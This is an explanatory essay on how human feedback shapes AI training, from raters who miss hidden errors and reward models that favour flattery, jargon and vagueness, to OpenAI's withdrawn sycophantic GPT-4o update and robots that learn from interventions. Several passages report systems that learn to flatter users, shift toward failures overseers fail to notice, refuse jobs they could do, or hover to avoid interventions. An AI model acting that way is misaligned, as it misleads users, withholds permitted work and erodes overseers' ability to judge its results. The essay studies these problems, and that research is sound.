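The remaining condition, that the model is already competent, depends less on the overseer. Current models meet it for many tasks, which makes penalties more useful than they would be for a beginner. But a competent model may still lack information about what a particular overseer wants. If a company wants its reports to open with an unusual phrase, penalising every other opening will take a very long time to produce it. Praise won't help either until the model happens to write the phrase, so the overseer would do better to show it an example.

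## Which way do raters of language models lean?

People who rate chatbot answers catch some faults far more reliably than others. A refusal is hard to miss, but a false date in a fluent paragraph looks like a true one until somebody checks it. How easy a fault is to see may matter more than any general lean towards criticism or praise, although existing studies weren't designed to compare the two.

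### The errors that raters miss

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had two groups of crowdworkers judge the same 900 texts, which included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models had written most of them. One group checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, false statements or refusal of a reasonable request. The other group scored overall quality from one to five by their own standards. The researchers used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

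Refusals lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source material had much smaller effects, and the four kinds of error with no effect were also the rarest. A refusal deserves a low score because the user gets nothing, but a false answer can be worse than none. Either the second group noticed the false statements and didn't much mind, or they missed them. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations because it relied on the first group's marks, which were probably incomplete too.

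A second experiment showed how incomplete such marks can be. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or assertive, and crowdworkers again marked the errors. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals. We calculated the last column as if every factual error the crowdworkers marked was real, so it gives the highest possible value of f, the rate at which they noticed failures.

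| Instruction to the model | Answers that crowdworkers marked as false | Answers that researchers found false | Highest possible f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones in the opposite order from the researchers. A model trained on their ratings would learn to sound assertive, even though the assertive answers were false about twice as often as the cautious ones. The cautious answers were often shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each tone and knew what they were testing, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

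These crowdworkers noticed at most about a fifth of the factual errors in ordinary answers, compared with the 90% of failures noticed by the overseer in the earlier example of 100 answers. They missed the rest despite instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Pay may be part of the reason, because they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, however long it took. The median payment worked out at over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes.

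There is weaker evidence that raters notice visible faults too readily. Crowdworkers marked formatting errors in 3.2% of ordinary answers, while the researchers found none. But if the true rate were 3.2%, a sample of about 60 answers would have a 15% chance of containing none. The crowdworkers' rate was higher than the researchers' in four of five versions of the experiment, not counting two that varied how complex the language was, but this is suggestive at best.

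The first experiment provides better evidence that one obvious fault can lead people to report other faults. As an attention check, the researchers included some answers that a model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though being paired with the wrong request doesn't make an answer less true. This resembles negativity dominance, in which one bad part lowers people's judgement of the whole.

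A good impression can have the opposite effect. Crowdworkers marked repetition in 1.2% of the assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. A confident tone seems to hide even some faults, such as repetition, that anyone can see without looking anything up.

The crowdworkers who checked for errors also gave an overall score, and for almost every kind of error, their scores correlated more strongly with the errors than the other group's did. A list of possible faults therefore seems to make people weigh faults more heavily, whatever their natural leaning.

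These models date from 2023. Newer ones make fewer obvious mistakes, so a larger share of their errors are probably ones that a hurried rater can't see. If that guess is right, f falls as models improve, even if the raters stay the same.

### The reasons raters give

Raters' written reasons could show more directly whether they choose answers for their merits or reject them for their faults. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) paid raters to compare two answers, say how much better one was, and explain why. In the guidelines, they told raters to put following instructions first, correctness second and formatting third, and to search the internet when unsure.

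A language model then classified 6,618 of these explanations by topic. It labelled 77.5% as discussing helpfulness, 61.4% correctness or completeness, 30.3% clarity and 23.6% length. Only 5.9% mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humour. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the guidelines kept raters focused on substance.

More specific questions make the result less reassuring. Asked whether each explanation discussed how informative the answers were, the language model said yes for 63.7%. For how truthful they were, the figure was 16.0%. A rater can see that an answer covers a subject without knowing whether what it says is true, so much of the apparent attention to correctness may have been attention to coverage. (Raters may also have checked the facts, found nothing wrong and not mentioned it.)

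The published analysis doesn't show whether raters mentioned faults or merits more often. It counts words related to each topic but adds favourable and unfavourable ones together, so "accurate" and "inaccurate" both count towards correctness. The lists for correctness and coherence, drawn from the 500 most common words in the explanations, contain 17 unfavourable words and 11 favourable ones. That may only mean that people have more ways to describe a fault. Raters could have written "clear" more often than all 17 unfavourable words combined.

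The dataset is public and contains 24,698 explanations, so a researcher could count the faults and merits they mention. Interpreting the count would be harder, because in a comparison one answer's merit is often the other's fault. "A gives the opening hours" and "B leaves out the opening hours" can describe the same difference. The guidelines also affect the balance, because under them raters should choose "much better" when only one answer is correct, and "slightly better" only when the two are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. Explanations of strong preferences should therefore mention more faults, whichever way raters naturally lean.

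The examples in the guidelines follow this pattern. The example of a slight preference cites strengths of the winner, namely its style and additional facts. The example of a strong preference cites faults of the loser, which used capital letters where the request asked for lower case and made false statements about respiration. Only the second fault would require some knowledge of biology to spot.

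Some of the failures that raters noticed never reached the training data, because raters could mark a pair as "neither response is valid" and the researchers excluded those judgements. The form had no equivalent option for two excellent responses, so raters had to choose the better one.

### Complaints and praise in chat logs

Ordinary users choose when to comment. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) looked for such comments in a public collection of chats with 25 language models. One of the researchers read 300 conversations, excluded those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 pieces of feedback in the remaining 223. Nine were positive. The other 92 consisted of 37 repeated or rephrased requests, 24 requests for clarification, 18 corrections and 13 statements that the answer was wrong.

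That makes about ten negative comments for each positive one, but the negative comments include requests for clarification, which may come from someone who is satisfied so far and wants to know more. Counting only the corrections and statements that the answer was wrong gives 31 negative comments to nine positive ones, or about three to one. The researchers also used software to find 173,859 pieces of feedback in the full collection, with about 15 negative for each positive. This ratio is less reliable than the hand count, because only 58 of the 134 pieces the software found in the conversations they had read were correct.

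*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found a similar imbalance among 372 Google software developers using an internal coding assistant. A language model judged the tone of each message that followed an answer. Of about 36,000 messages, 7% were negative, 1% positive and 75% neutral. The rest opened a conversation, so there was no answer to react to.

Data from ChatGPT suggest the opposite. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises research in which software classified users' follow-up messages. By mid-2025, positive follow-ups were more than four times as common as negative ones. However, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* notes that human annotators barely agreed with one another about the quality of an interaction, with an agreement score of 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

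| Source | What counts as negative | Negative comments for each positive one |
|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, hand count | Corrections, complaints, rephrasing, requests for clarification | 10 |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, hand count | Corrections and complaints only | 3 |
| Nam and colleagues | Negative tone | 7 |
| eDiscovery Today, on ChatGPT | Follow-up that suggests a bad interaction | Under 0.25 |

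Much of the disagreement may come from how neutral messages are counted. Most of the Google developers went on to their next request, and the two conflicting rules in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* lead to opposite interpretations of this. If moving on counts as approval, the Google figures become 76% positive and 7% negative, or about 11 to one in favour of the assistant. If neutral messages count as negative, the ratio becomes 82 to one against it.

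As with the Greek teachers' praise, the ratio of positive to negative comments is hard to interpret without the success rate. If 80% of the answers were good, users who were equally likely to comment on a success or a failure would leave four positive comments for each negative one, roughly as in the ChatGPT data. At the same success rate, the hand count of 92 negative comments to nine positive ones would mean that users were about 41 times as likely to comment on a failure as on a success. If only corrections and complaints were counted as negative, the figure would be about 14.

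Users have more reason to comment on failures than on successes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that correcting a model may produce a better answer, whereas thanking it has little practical benefit. This would keep s low even among users who appreciated every good answer.

Satisfied users may also end the conversation sooner. In the Google data, conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns, while positive ones lasted six and neutral ones four. The last answer in a conversation gets no reply, and these answers made up about 17% of all answers in the 6,300 conversations. If users often stop once they have what they need, chat logs will systematically lack feedback on the answers that worked.

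For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Complaints were common in later messages and praise was rare. But a conversation may reach a fifth message because the first four answers fell short.

Praise isn't always a sign of a good answer, either. In one of their two datasets, Liu and colleagues found that much of the praise came from users who were trying to get the model to ignore its safety rules and encouraged it when it complied. A developer who trained on all praise would reward those answers too. The researchers also trained two older models to repeat praised answers and avoid criticised ones, with mixed results. On a test of difficult requests, one model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on the first dataset, while the other's rose from −19.0 to 11.7 after training on the second.

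The missing praise may also add little to training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a model on about 8,400 praised answers, and three automated judges preferred its answers to the original model's in 70%, 72% and 78% of cases. For a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen chats, the figures were 64%, 68% and 75%. Most of the gain therefore came from learning to answer like a chatbot, and the users' praise added only three to six percentage points. Praise might have added more, or nothing, for a model that already answered well.

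Feedback buttons avoid the need to interpret text, but few people press them. The Google developers used thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 turns, or 0.6%, and Nam and colleagues don't report how many were of each kind. Like Metz and colleagues, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, warns that the buttons may mainly capture strong reactions. If so, the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down would reveal little about how users judge ordinary answers.

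### Preferences that the raters didn't have

A reward model can have leanings that its human raters lack. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five superficial features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to contain more of it while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Three people compared each pair, and so did four reward models trained on the same preference data.

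On average, the features correlated with the reward models' choices at +0.36 and with people's choices at −0.12, so the reward models clearly favoured the features and people slightly disliked them. The reward models and other automated judges disagreed with the majority of people on about 39% of pairs.

The averages combine features that raters treated differently. In a sample of the reward models' training data, raters chose the answer structured as a list 65.5% of the time when the other was not, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the reward models turned small imbalances like these into strong preferences. This can happen even if raters don't like jargon. If experts' answers tend to be more accurate and also contain more technical terms, a reward model may learn to give higher scores to answers that contain those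 terms.

The researchers suggest, but did not test, that vague statements escape penalties because they are harder to prove wrong. A fact-checker has nothing to mark in "Exercise supports health" but can check a specific claim about blood pressure. If this explanation is right, raters who reliably noticed specific errors but ignored specific merits would push a model towards saying less.

The experiment may understate how much people favor such features. Rewriting an answer to exaggerate its flattery probably makes the flattery easier to spot, and people may be less charmed by praise for a stranger's question than by praise for their own. Still, the results mean that developers can't infer raters' preferences from a model's behavior. A chatbot might be wordy because raters preferred long answers, or because its reward model scored long answers higher even though raters didn't prefer them.

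To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with the superficial feature was the rejected one, without changing the raters' judgements. The models' overall disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. For flattery, it rose slightly, from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the original models already chose flattering answers less often than people did, and the extra training made them choose such answers even less often.

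### The flattering update of 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how a fault can draw no complaints and go undetected in testing. According to OpenAI, the model complimented users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, including a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down, new uses of memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

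OpenAI's published account doesn't show that users are too generous. The company calls its explanation an early assessment, and gives neither the number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings nor a test of the effect of those ratings alone. Users might have rewarded flattery with a thumbs-up. They might equally have pressed thumbs-down whenever the model disagreed with them, in which case training on complaints alone would also have produced a model that flatters.

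Flattery is also unusually hard to notice. The person best placed to report it is the one being flattered, and bad advice may take weeks to cause harm. Before OpenAI released an overly flattering model update, it tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery. It released the update because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

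### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The annotation studies, chat logs and OpenAI's account all fit with raters responding to what they can easily see. They can't rule out that raters also lean towards faults in general, because they mostly measured how well people notice faults, not how well they notice merits that are equally easy or hard to see. Crowdworkers may miss a correct but obscure warning just as often as a false date.

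Researchers could test this by planting both. They would start with answers that specialists had verified, then make four versions of each. An answer about a train journey might contain one of the following:

- a visible fault, such as a timetable with its columns out of line
- a hidden fault, such as the wrong time for the last train
- a visible merit, such as a clear summary of the route
- a hidden merit, such as a correct warning that a station is closed on Sundays

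Before the experiment, specialists who knew about the changes would judge how much each should raise or lower the score. The researchers would keep only sets of four in which the changes were about equally important. Otherwise, raters might notice some changes more often only because they matter more, as wrong times matter more than neat columns. Each rater would see one version, score it and write down what influenced them. The explanations would show which changes raters noticed, and comparing the scores with those for the unaltered answer would show how much weight raters gave them.

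The table shows hypothetical noticing rates under three explanations.

| Explanation | Visible fault | Hidden fault | Visible merit | Hidden merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters lean towards faults | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Raters notice what is easy to see | 70% | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| Both | 80% | 30% | 50% | 10% |

The researchers should also give some randomly chosen raters enough time and money to check every claim. If those raters caught most of the hidden faults, developers could largely solve the problem by paying for longer reviews. If they still missed them, developers would need raters with more expertise or better checking tools.

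The test wouldn't have to be large. With about 400 independent judgements of each version, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between noticing rates of 50% and 60%. Four versions would take 1,600 judgements, well under half of the 4,440 that Hosking and colleagues collected for their first experiment. Most of the work would be finding merits and faults that specialists agree are equally important.

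## Does avoiding noticed failures produce the right behaviour?

If an overseer records failures much more often than successes, a delivery robot that can turn down jobs may learn to refuse ones it would probably have done well, because refusing is an easy way to avoid criticism. A robot that has to take every job may learn the same thing from this overseer as from one who records both equally often. The harm depends on what else the system could do, and on whether some failures are easier to notice than others.

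### When trying pays

Suppose a recorded success earns +1, a recorded failure earns −1, and silence and abstention both earn 0. An attempt with a probability p of success then has an average reward of

sp − f(1 − p).

Trying beats abstaining only when this is above zero, which means that p must exceed f / (f + s). If the overseer records successes and failures equally often, the threshold is 50%. For the overseer in the example of 100 answers (f = 0.9, s = 0.1), it is 90%. A robot with an 80% chance of delivering a parcel would earn 0.08 − 0.18 = −0.10 on average by trying, so it learns to leave the parcel at the depot. (If it counted silence as approval, worth +1, the threshold would be 44%.)

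To see how much value this loses, suppose the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the jobs on offer, and a success is really worth +1 and a failure −1. A learner that attempts every job whose chance of success is above a threshold t gains an average of t(1 − t) per job offered.

| Failures recorded, relative to successes | Threshold | Jobs attempted | Average value per job offered |
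|---|---|---|---|
| A third as often | 25% | 75% | 0.19 |
| Equally often | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Twice as often | 67% | 33% | 0.22 |
| 9 times as often | 90% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 41 times as often | 98% | 2% | 0.02 |

The learner trained by the failure-focused overseer keeps 0.09 out of a possible 0.25. The last row uses the ratio implied by the hand-counted chat logs if 80% of the answers were good. A mild slant does little damage, because the loss is the square of the distance between the threshold and 50%. Leniency does as much damage as an equal slant the other way, since the learner in the first row takes on too many jobs that it will probably fail.

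A manager who relied on complaints would not notice the successes lost when a learner became more cautious. Suppose a learner attempts only jobs where its chance of success is at least 50%. Out of 1,000 jobs, it attempts 500, succeeding at 375 and failing at 125. If the threshold rises to 90%, it attempts 100, succeeding at 95 and failing at 5. Failures fall by 96%, and the success rate among attempted jobs rises from 75% to 95%. A manager who looked only at those two changes would think the training had gone very well, although the learner now completes 280 fewer jobs.

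Counting failures nine times as heavily as successes has the same effect as recording them nine times as often. Some test designers weight failures more heavily on purpose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t), so that answering raises the expected score only if the model's confidence exceeds t. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) uses the same rule to study how many examples a learner needs as the threshold rises. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent version in which a correct answer earns 1 − t and a mistake loses t. At 90%, those scores are 0.1 and −0.9. These are exactly the average rewards that the failure-focused overseer gives for a success and a failure,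 so that overseer unintentionally applies the same strict rule.

A high confidence threshold may suit the job. If a failed delivery does nine times as much harm as a successful one does good, 90% is the right threshold, and the overseer's habit of overlooking successes happens to produce it. But engineers who don't know about the habit might add a ninefold penalty for failures, which would raise the threshold to 81/82, or almost 99%. Cursor's engineers, by contrast, deliberately chose their 25% threshold for code suggestions.

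The calculation also assumes that the learner knows its chance of succeeding at each job. Terven and colleagues point out that a scoring rule gives a learner an incentive to abstain at the right time but doesn't teach it when to abstain, and the changes they tested in reinforcement learning did not consistently improve results. A learner that misjudges its chances would refuse some easy jobs and attempt some hopeless ones, so it would keep less than 0.09.

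### When the slant changes nothing

Now suppose that a robot has to pick up a mug and can only choose how. Gripping the handle works 80% of the time and gripping the rim works 60% of the time. If every result were recorded, the average rewards would be 0.6 for the handle and 0.2 for the rim. Under the failure-focused overseer, they are −0.10 and −0.30. Gripping the handle still scores higher, and the robot can't avoid a negative average by choosing an option worth 0, because there isn't one.

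This holds generally, because the average reward can be rewritten as (f + s)p − f, which rises with p unless f and s are both zero. Even an overseer who never records a success leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. Missing successes does shrink the differences between actions, however. The average rewards of the two grips differ by 0.4 in the full record and 0.2 in the overseer's, so the robot may need more practice to tell the grips apart, but it should still come to prefer the same one.

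The result holds only if the robot has to act, and f and s must each be the same for every action. In a job with many steps, the robot also must not be able to finish early by giving up. If each further move brings an average reward of −0.1, the robot gets the most reward by ending the job at once. This is the reverse of the positive reward cycle, in which surplus praise makes an agent carry on forever.

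A reward that doesn't depend on the overseer can also prevent harm. In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained simulated cars that earned 10 points for getting through a stretch of traffic, lost 10 for a collision and lost another 10 for a human takeover. Wu and colleagues argue that the takeover penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, provided that people always step in when the next state would be unacceptable. This is easiest to accept when the best policy never needs a takeover, because the penalty can then lower only other policies' scores. They concede that the condition is hard to meet in practice, because judgement varies between people and with a person's physical and mental state. The reward for getting through traffic doesn't depend on that judgement, so the car still has an incentive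 to finish when supervision is poor.

### Failures that are harder to see

The ranking can change when f differs between actions. Suppose a machine can pack glasses in two ways. Method A succeeds 80% of the time. When it fails it smashes glasses, and the overseer records 90% of these failures. Method B succeeds 60% of the time. When it fails it leaves hairline cracks, and the overseer records 20% of these failures.

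| Record used for training | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Every result | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Few successes recorded (s = 0.1) | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Most successes recorded (s = 0.9) | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Most successes recorded, and missed failures treated as successes | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Method B fails twice as often, but it scores better in the second row because its failures are much less visible. When overseers record no successes, each method's penalty is its failure rate multiplied by the rate at which its failures are noticed. Training can lower this penalty by making failures rarer or by shifting towards failures that people tend to miss, and the score doesn't show which happened. The shift can happen without the system intending it or knowing that anyone is watching.

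Recording more successes corrects the ranking in the third row, but only because the overseer says nothing about cracked glasses. In the last row, the overseer counts every glass without a noticed fault as a success, and the extra praise favours the worse method by a wide margin. Praise therefore helps only if overseers can tell real successes from failures they haven't noticed. When they can't, inspecting Method B's glasses more closely would help more than praising either method more.

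### What avoiding interventions leaves open

When an emergency stop is the only feedback, it records failures but not successes, so s is zero and the threshold f / (f + s) is 100%. Trying then never beats abstaining, and ties with it only if success is certain. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) examines what robots learn from this kind of supervision.

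The analysis describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Treating those frequencies as coordinates makes each policy a point in a space with many dimensions, and the possible points together form a solid with flat faces. The rate of interventions changes linearly across this solid, so the policies with the fewest interventions always make up one of its faces, which may be a single corner or a large flat side.

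Its size depends on the overseer. If the overseer stops the robot whenever it departs from the best possible action, only the best policy avoids every stop, and the face is a single point. If the overseer objects to only one action in one situation, a vast number of policies avoid every stop, including many that do nothing useful. (Avoiding stops can rule out more than the actions that trigger them. Rolling onto a steep ramp may draw no stop, but the robot must learn not to do it if it will then be going too fast to avoid one.)

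Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the interventions are by taking all the policies on that face and finding the largest difference in true reward between any two of them. If r is the true reward and d and d′ are two points on the face, the measure is

the largest possible value of (average r under d) − (average r under d′).

The overseer is informative when this measure is small, because every policy that avoids interventions is then nearly as good as the best of them. Suppose that delivering a parcel is worth 1, staying parked is worth 0, and the overseer stops the robot only when it is about to hit something. Careful delivery and staying parked both avoid every stop, so the measure is 1, the difference between their values, and the interventions give no reason to prefer one to the other.

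No general rule for choosing among such policies can solve this, because whichever policy a rule picks, there is provably some true reward under which another policy on the same face would have been better. The missing information has to come from a source other than the interventions.

One demonstration of the problem used Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a landing pad. The simulated overseer intervened if the lander was descending too fast near the ground. An existing method called RLIF, which gives a reward of −1 for an intervention and 0 otherwise, learned to stay away from the ground. This fully satisfied the overseer, but the spacecraft never landed. Repeated training runs avoided landing in noticeably different ways, as expected in theory when many policies earn the same reward. In another simulation, where a two-legged "cheetah" has to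 run, RLIF bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

The researchers' own method, RIFT, starts with a prior policy that knows something about the task but performs poorly. They made theirs by training a model to imitate demonstrations. RIFT then minimises

interventions + ω × (distance from the prior policy),

where the distance compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action, and ω is a small number (0.001 for the lander). When ω is very small, this amounts to choosing among the policies that avoid interventions and giving each action a reward equal to the logarithm of its probability under the prior. If the prior would descend with a probability of 50% and climb with a probability of 5%, descending earns −0.7 and climbing −3.0. The lander now has a reason to go down, and it learned to land. RLIF also favours variety in its actions, but that gives it no reason to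 prefer the ground to the sky.

RIFT also worked with careless simulated overseers. The overseers' default rule was to intervene whenever an action was worse than the best available one by more than a set amount.

| Overseer | Success with RLIF | Success with RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Intervenes at once | 62% | 99% |
| Intervenes 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 90% of moments when it should intervene | 45% | 99% |
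| Misses 99% of those moments | 20% | 95% |
| Would raise a false alarm in 90% of successful runs | 67% | 91% |
| Would raise a false alarm in 99% of successful runs | 59% | 61% |

Missed interventions did little harm to RIFT, because missing every kind of failure equally often doesn't change the ranking of actions. The miss rates are also less extreme than they look, because they apply to each time step. An overseer who misses 99% of the moments in a failure that lasts 50 steps has a 39% chance of catching it. False alarms do more damage because each one ends the run, so the robot learns nothing about what would have come next.

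RIFT is limited by how informative its prior is. When the prior had learned only from interventions, it succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely improved on that. RIFT also did not fix failures outside the overseer's rule. When the rule covered only the lander's horizontal behaviour, some RIFT landers crashed into the ground, which the rule didn't forbid. RIFT could still find new solutions while staying close to the prior. In one test, the overseer objected even to the descent speeds that an expert would use. RIFT learned to approach very slowly, and sometimes to circle round for a second attempt, which neither the expert nor the prior had done.

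Engineers can also accidentally make the slant worse by telling the learning algorithm that no reward follows an emergency stop, because the stop ends the run. Pronovost and colleagues tried this with the penalty for interventions set to zero. The policy still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed, because each stop removed all the reward that could otherwise have followed. The researchers instead treat a stop as an interruption and keep the estimate of what would have followed.

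Every overseer in these experiments was a program, because the researchers wanted more precise control over the interventions than people could have given them and because the lander trained for 2.5 million steps. This makes the experiments a good test of the theory but a poor guide to how often the problem arises, since a person who knew the lander was supposed to land would probably object to one that hovered.

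### When people step in

The best evidence on what people object to comes from *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026). Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three manipulation tasks, which produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. They could take over with a hand controller at any time. The researchers also trained an expert policy for each task and used it to estimate the value of every state, meaning how close the robot was to success.

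People took over when the robot had stopped making progress, and this held for all eight participants and all three tasks. Takeovers differed from other moments in how value had changed over the preceding steps, where it had levelled off or fallen. The robot's actions just before a takeover were hardly worse than its other actions, which suggests that people were not reacting to single errors.

The researchers turned this into a model in which a person is more likely to intervene if the value has changed by less than some threshold over the last k steps. The best-fitting version used nine steps and a threshold of −0.158, so it picks out robots that are losing ground more than ones that are standing still. On held-out data, the model predicted 61% of interventions, compared with 45% for a model based on single bad actions. But only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted took place, compared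 with 11% for the other model. Lack of progress predicts interventions better than single errors do, but most of what makes a person step in at a particular moment remains unexplained.

The researchers say participants intervened when they judged that the robot was unsuccessful or not making enough progress. If participants were also instructed to do this, they may have been watching for stalls because they were asked to, and that possibility weakens the finding.

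Other studies suggest the same thing, however. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore tunnels and could help it once per mission. Novices said they helped because of stalling, nearby obstacles and repeated visits to the same area. They intervened earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. Participants in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) relied on similar cues, namely whether the robot stopped, slowed down or went back over explored ground. They also found it hard to watch the robot while sorting objects as a second task, and most real overseers have other tasks too. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, the timing of corrections depended on several features of the robot's motion, such as its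 alignment and efficiency, and people often waited until the end of the task to correct it.

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) offers a rival model, in which a person intervenes if their own next action looks better than the one they expect from the robot, by enough to justify the effort. This explains why someone would grab the arm of a robot approaching a glass jar but not a plastic one. In a study with ten people, who intervened about 30–40% of the time, the model predicted interventions better than a neural network without this structure. But it uses only the present state, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait for the robot to fail in some recoverable way before they take over. The two models may suit different dangers, because a person can't wait nine steps to see how things turn out when a jar is about to fall.

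If the overseer penalises the robot for doing nothing with probability g, doing nothing no longer has an expected reward of 0. Trying then has the higher expected reward when p exceeds (f − g) / (f + s). The table again uses the failure-focused overseer and the same even spread of jobs.

| Chance of a penalty for doing nothing (g) | Threshold for trying | Average value per job offered |
|---|---|---|
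| 0 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0 |

An overseer who penalises 40% of refusals cancels the slant exactly, without recording any more successes. One who penalises refusals as reliably as failures does more harm than the original slant, because the robot then attempts everything and fails half the time. Penalising inactivity can therefore make up for missing praise, but only up to a point, and only when people can see the inactivity. A robot that keeps moving but achieves nothing may go unpenalised for longer than one that sits still.

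Reacting to stalls causes a different problem, because the penalty arrives late. The mistake that left a robot stuck may have happened well before anyone took over, in which case a learner that attributes the failure to the last few actions will penalise the wrong ones. Delay seriously harmed RLIF's performance in the simulations. A single error from which the robot recovers may bring no penalty, which could be useful because it leaves the robot free to experiment.

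*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives supervisors a procedure for when to intervene, because the timing strongly affected how well training converged. The supervisor guides the robot through the first three to five attempts. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, the supervisor lets it carry on until time runs out. If it goes wrong twice in the same place, the supervisor steps in early on the next attempt, at the point where the error began. After five consecutive failures, the supervisor demonstrates the whole task again. The researchers admit that nobody can follow this strictly. A learner that treated a lack of intervention as approval would be badly misled, because supervisors following the procedure don't intervene in some of the worst failures.

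### Rewarding the correction

A person who takes over also shows the robot an action to take, which an emergency stop doesn't. Copying these corrections exactly would be a mistake, because the ones that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded were often poor. An expert would have needed about three times as many steps to finish after a typical corrective action as after the best action, compared with about twice as many for ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal than before. People also sometimes corrected towards a different solution from the one the robot was learning, such as gripping an object from the left instead of the right.

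Their method, also called Q-OIL, therefore treats a correction as a hint about where to explore. Every step taken under human control earns a small bonus on top of the task's own reward (0.025 in the simulated tasks, where finishing the task earned 1). The robot becomes more likely to try actions like the human's, and the task reward then shows whether they work. As the robot improves, people intervene less, so the bonuses make up less of the training data and have less influence.

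The robot might learn to make mistakes that lead to a human takeover. Reinforcement learning normally gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. Suppose a takeover lasts 20 steps and the robot has learned to repeat the human's moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, those steps bring bonuses worth 0.46 in total. If the mistake that led to the takeover got credit for those bonuses, it would look almost half as good as finishing the task.

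Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of future reward. The first counts only the task reward. The second, which guides the robot's choices, adds the bonus for the current step but takes its estimate of later reward from the first. A corrective action therefore gets its own bonus, and the mistake before it gets none. In a small grid world where the robot had to walk to a goal, using a single estimate spread the bonus to every square the robot had visited, and the robot got stuck. With two estimates, the values rose steadily towards the goal. In the simulated arm tasks, Q-OIL's performance stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas the single-estimate version got worse as the bonus grew.

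Teegavarapu and colleagues report that Q-OIL achieved success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods, in simulation and on real robots, with about 30% less human effort. Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL did best. RLIF, which penalises the robot for needing help, failed to learn within the time allowed. On the three tasks with a single real arm, one person supervised all the training, and the researchers tested each policy in only 10 to 20 attempts.

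The fairest test of the bonus compares the full method with a version without the bonus that still imitates the corrections and learns from the task reward. The researchers ran this comparison on a two-armed robot.

| Task | Success without the bonus | Success with the bonus | Training steps under human control, without and with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% of 30 attempts | 50% of 30 attempts | 25% and 18% |
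| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% of 10 attempts | 70% of 10 attempts | 24% and 11% |

The backpack result is too large to be explained by chance in the 30 attempts, although chance in training could still have affected it. The coffee result is a difference of four attempts.

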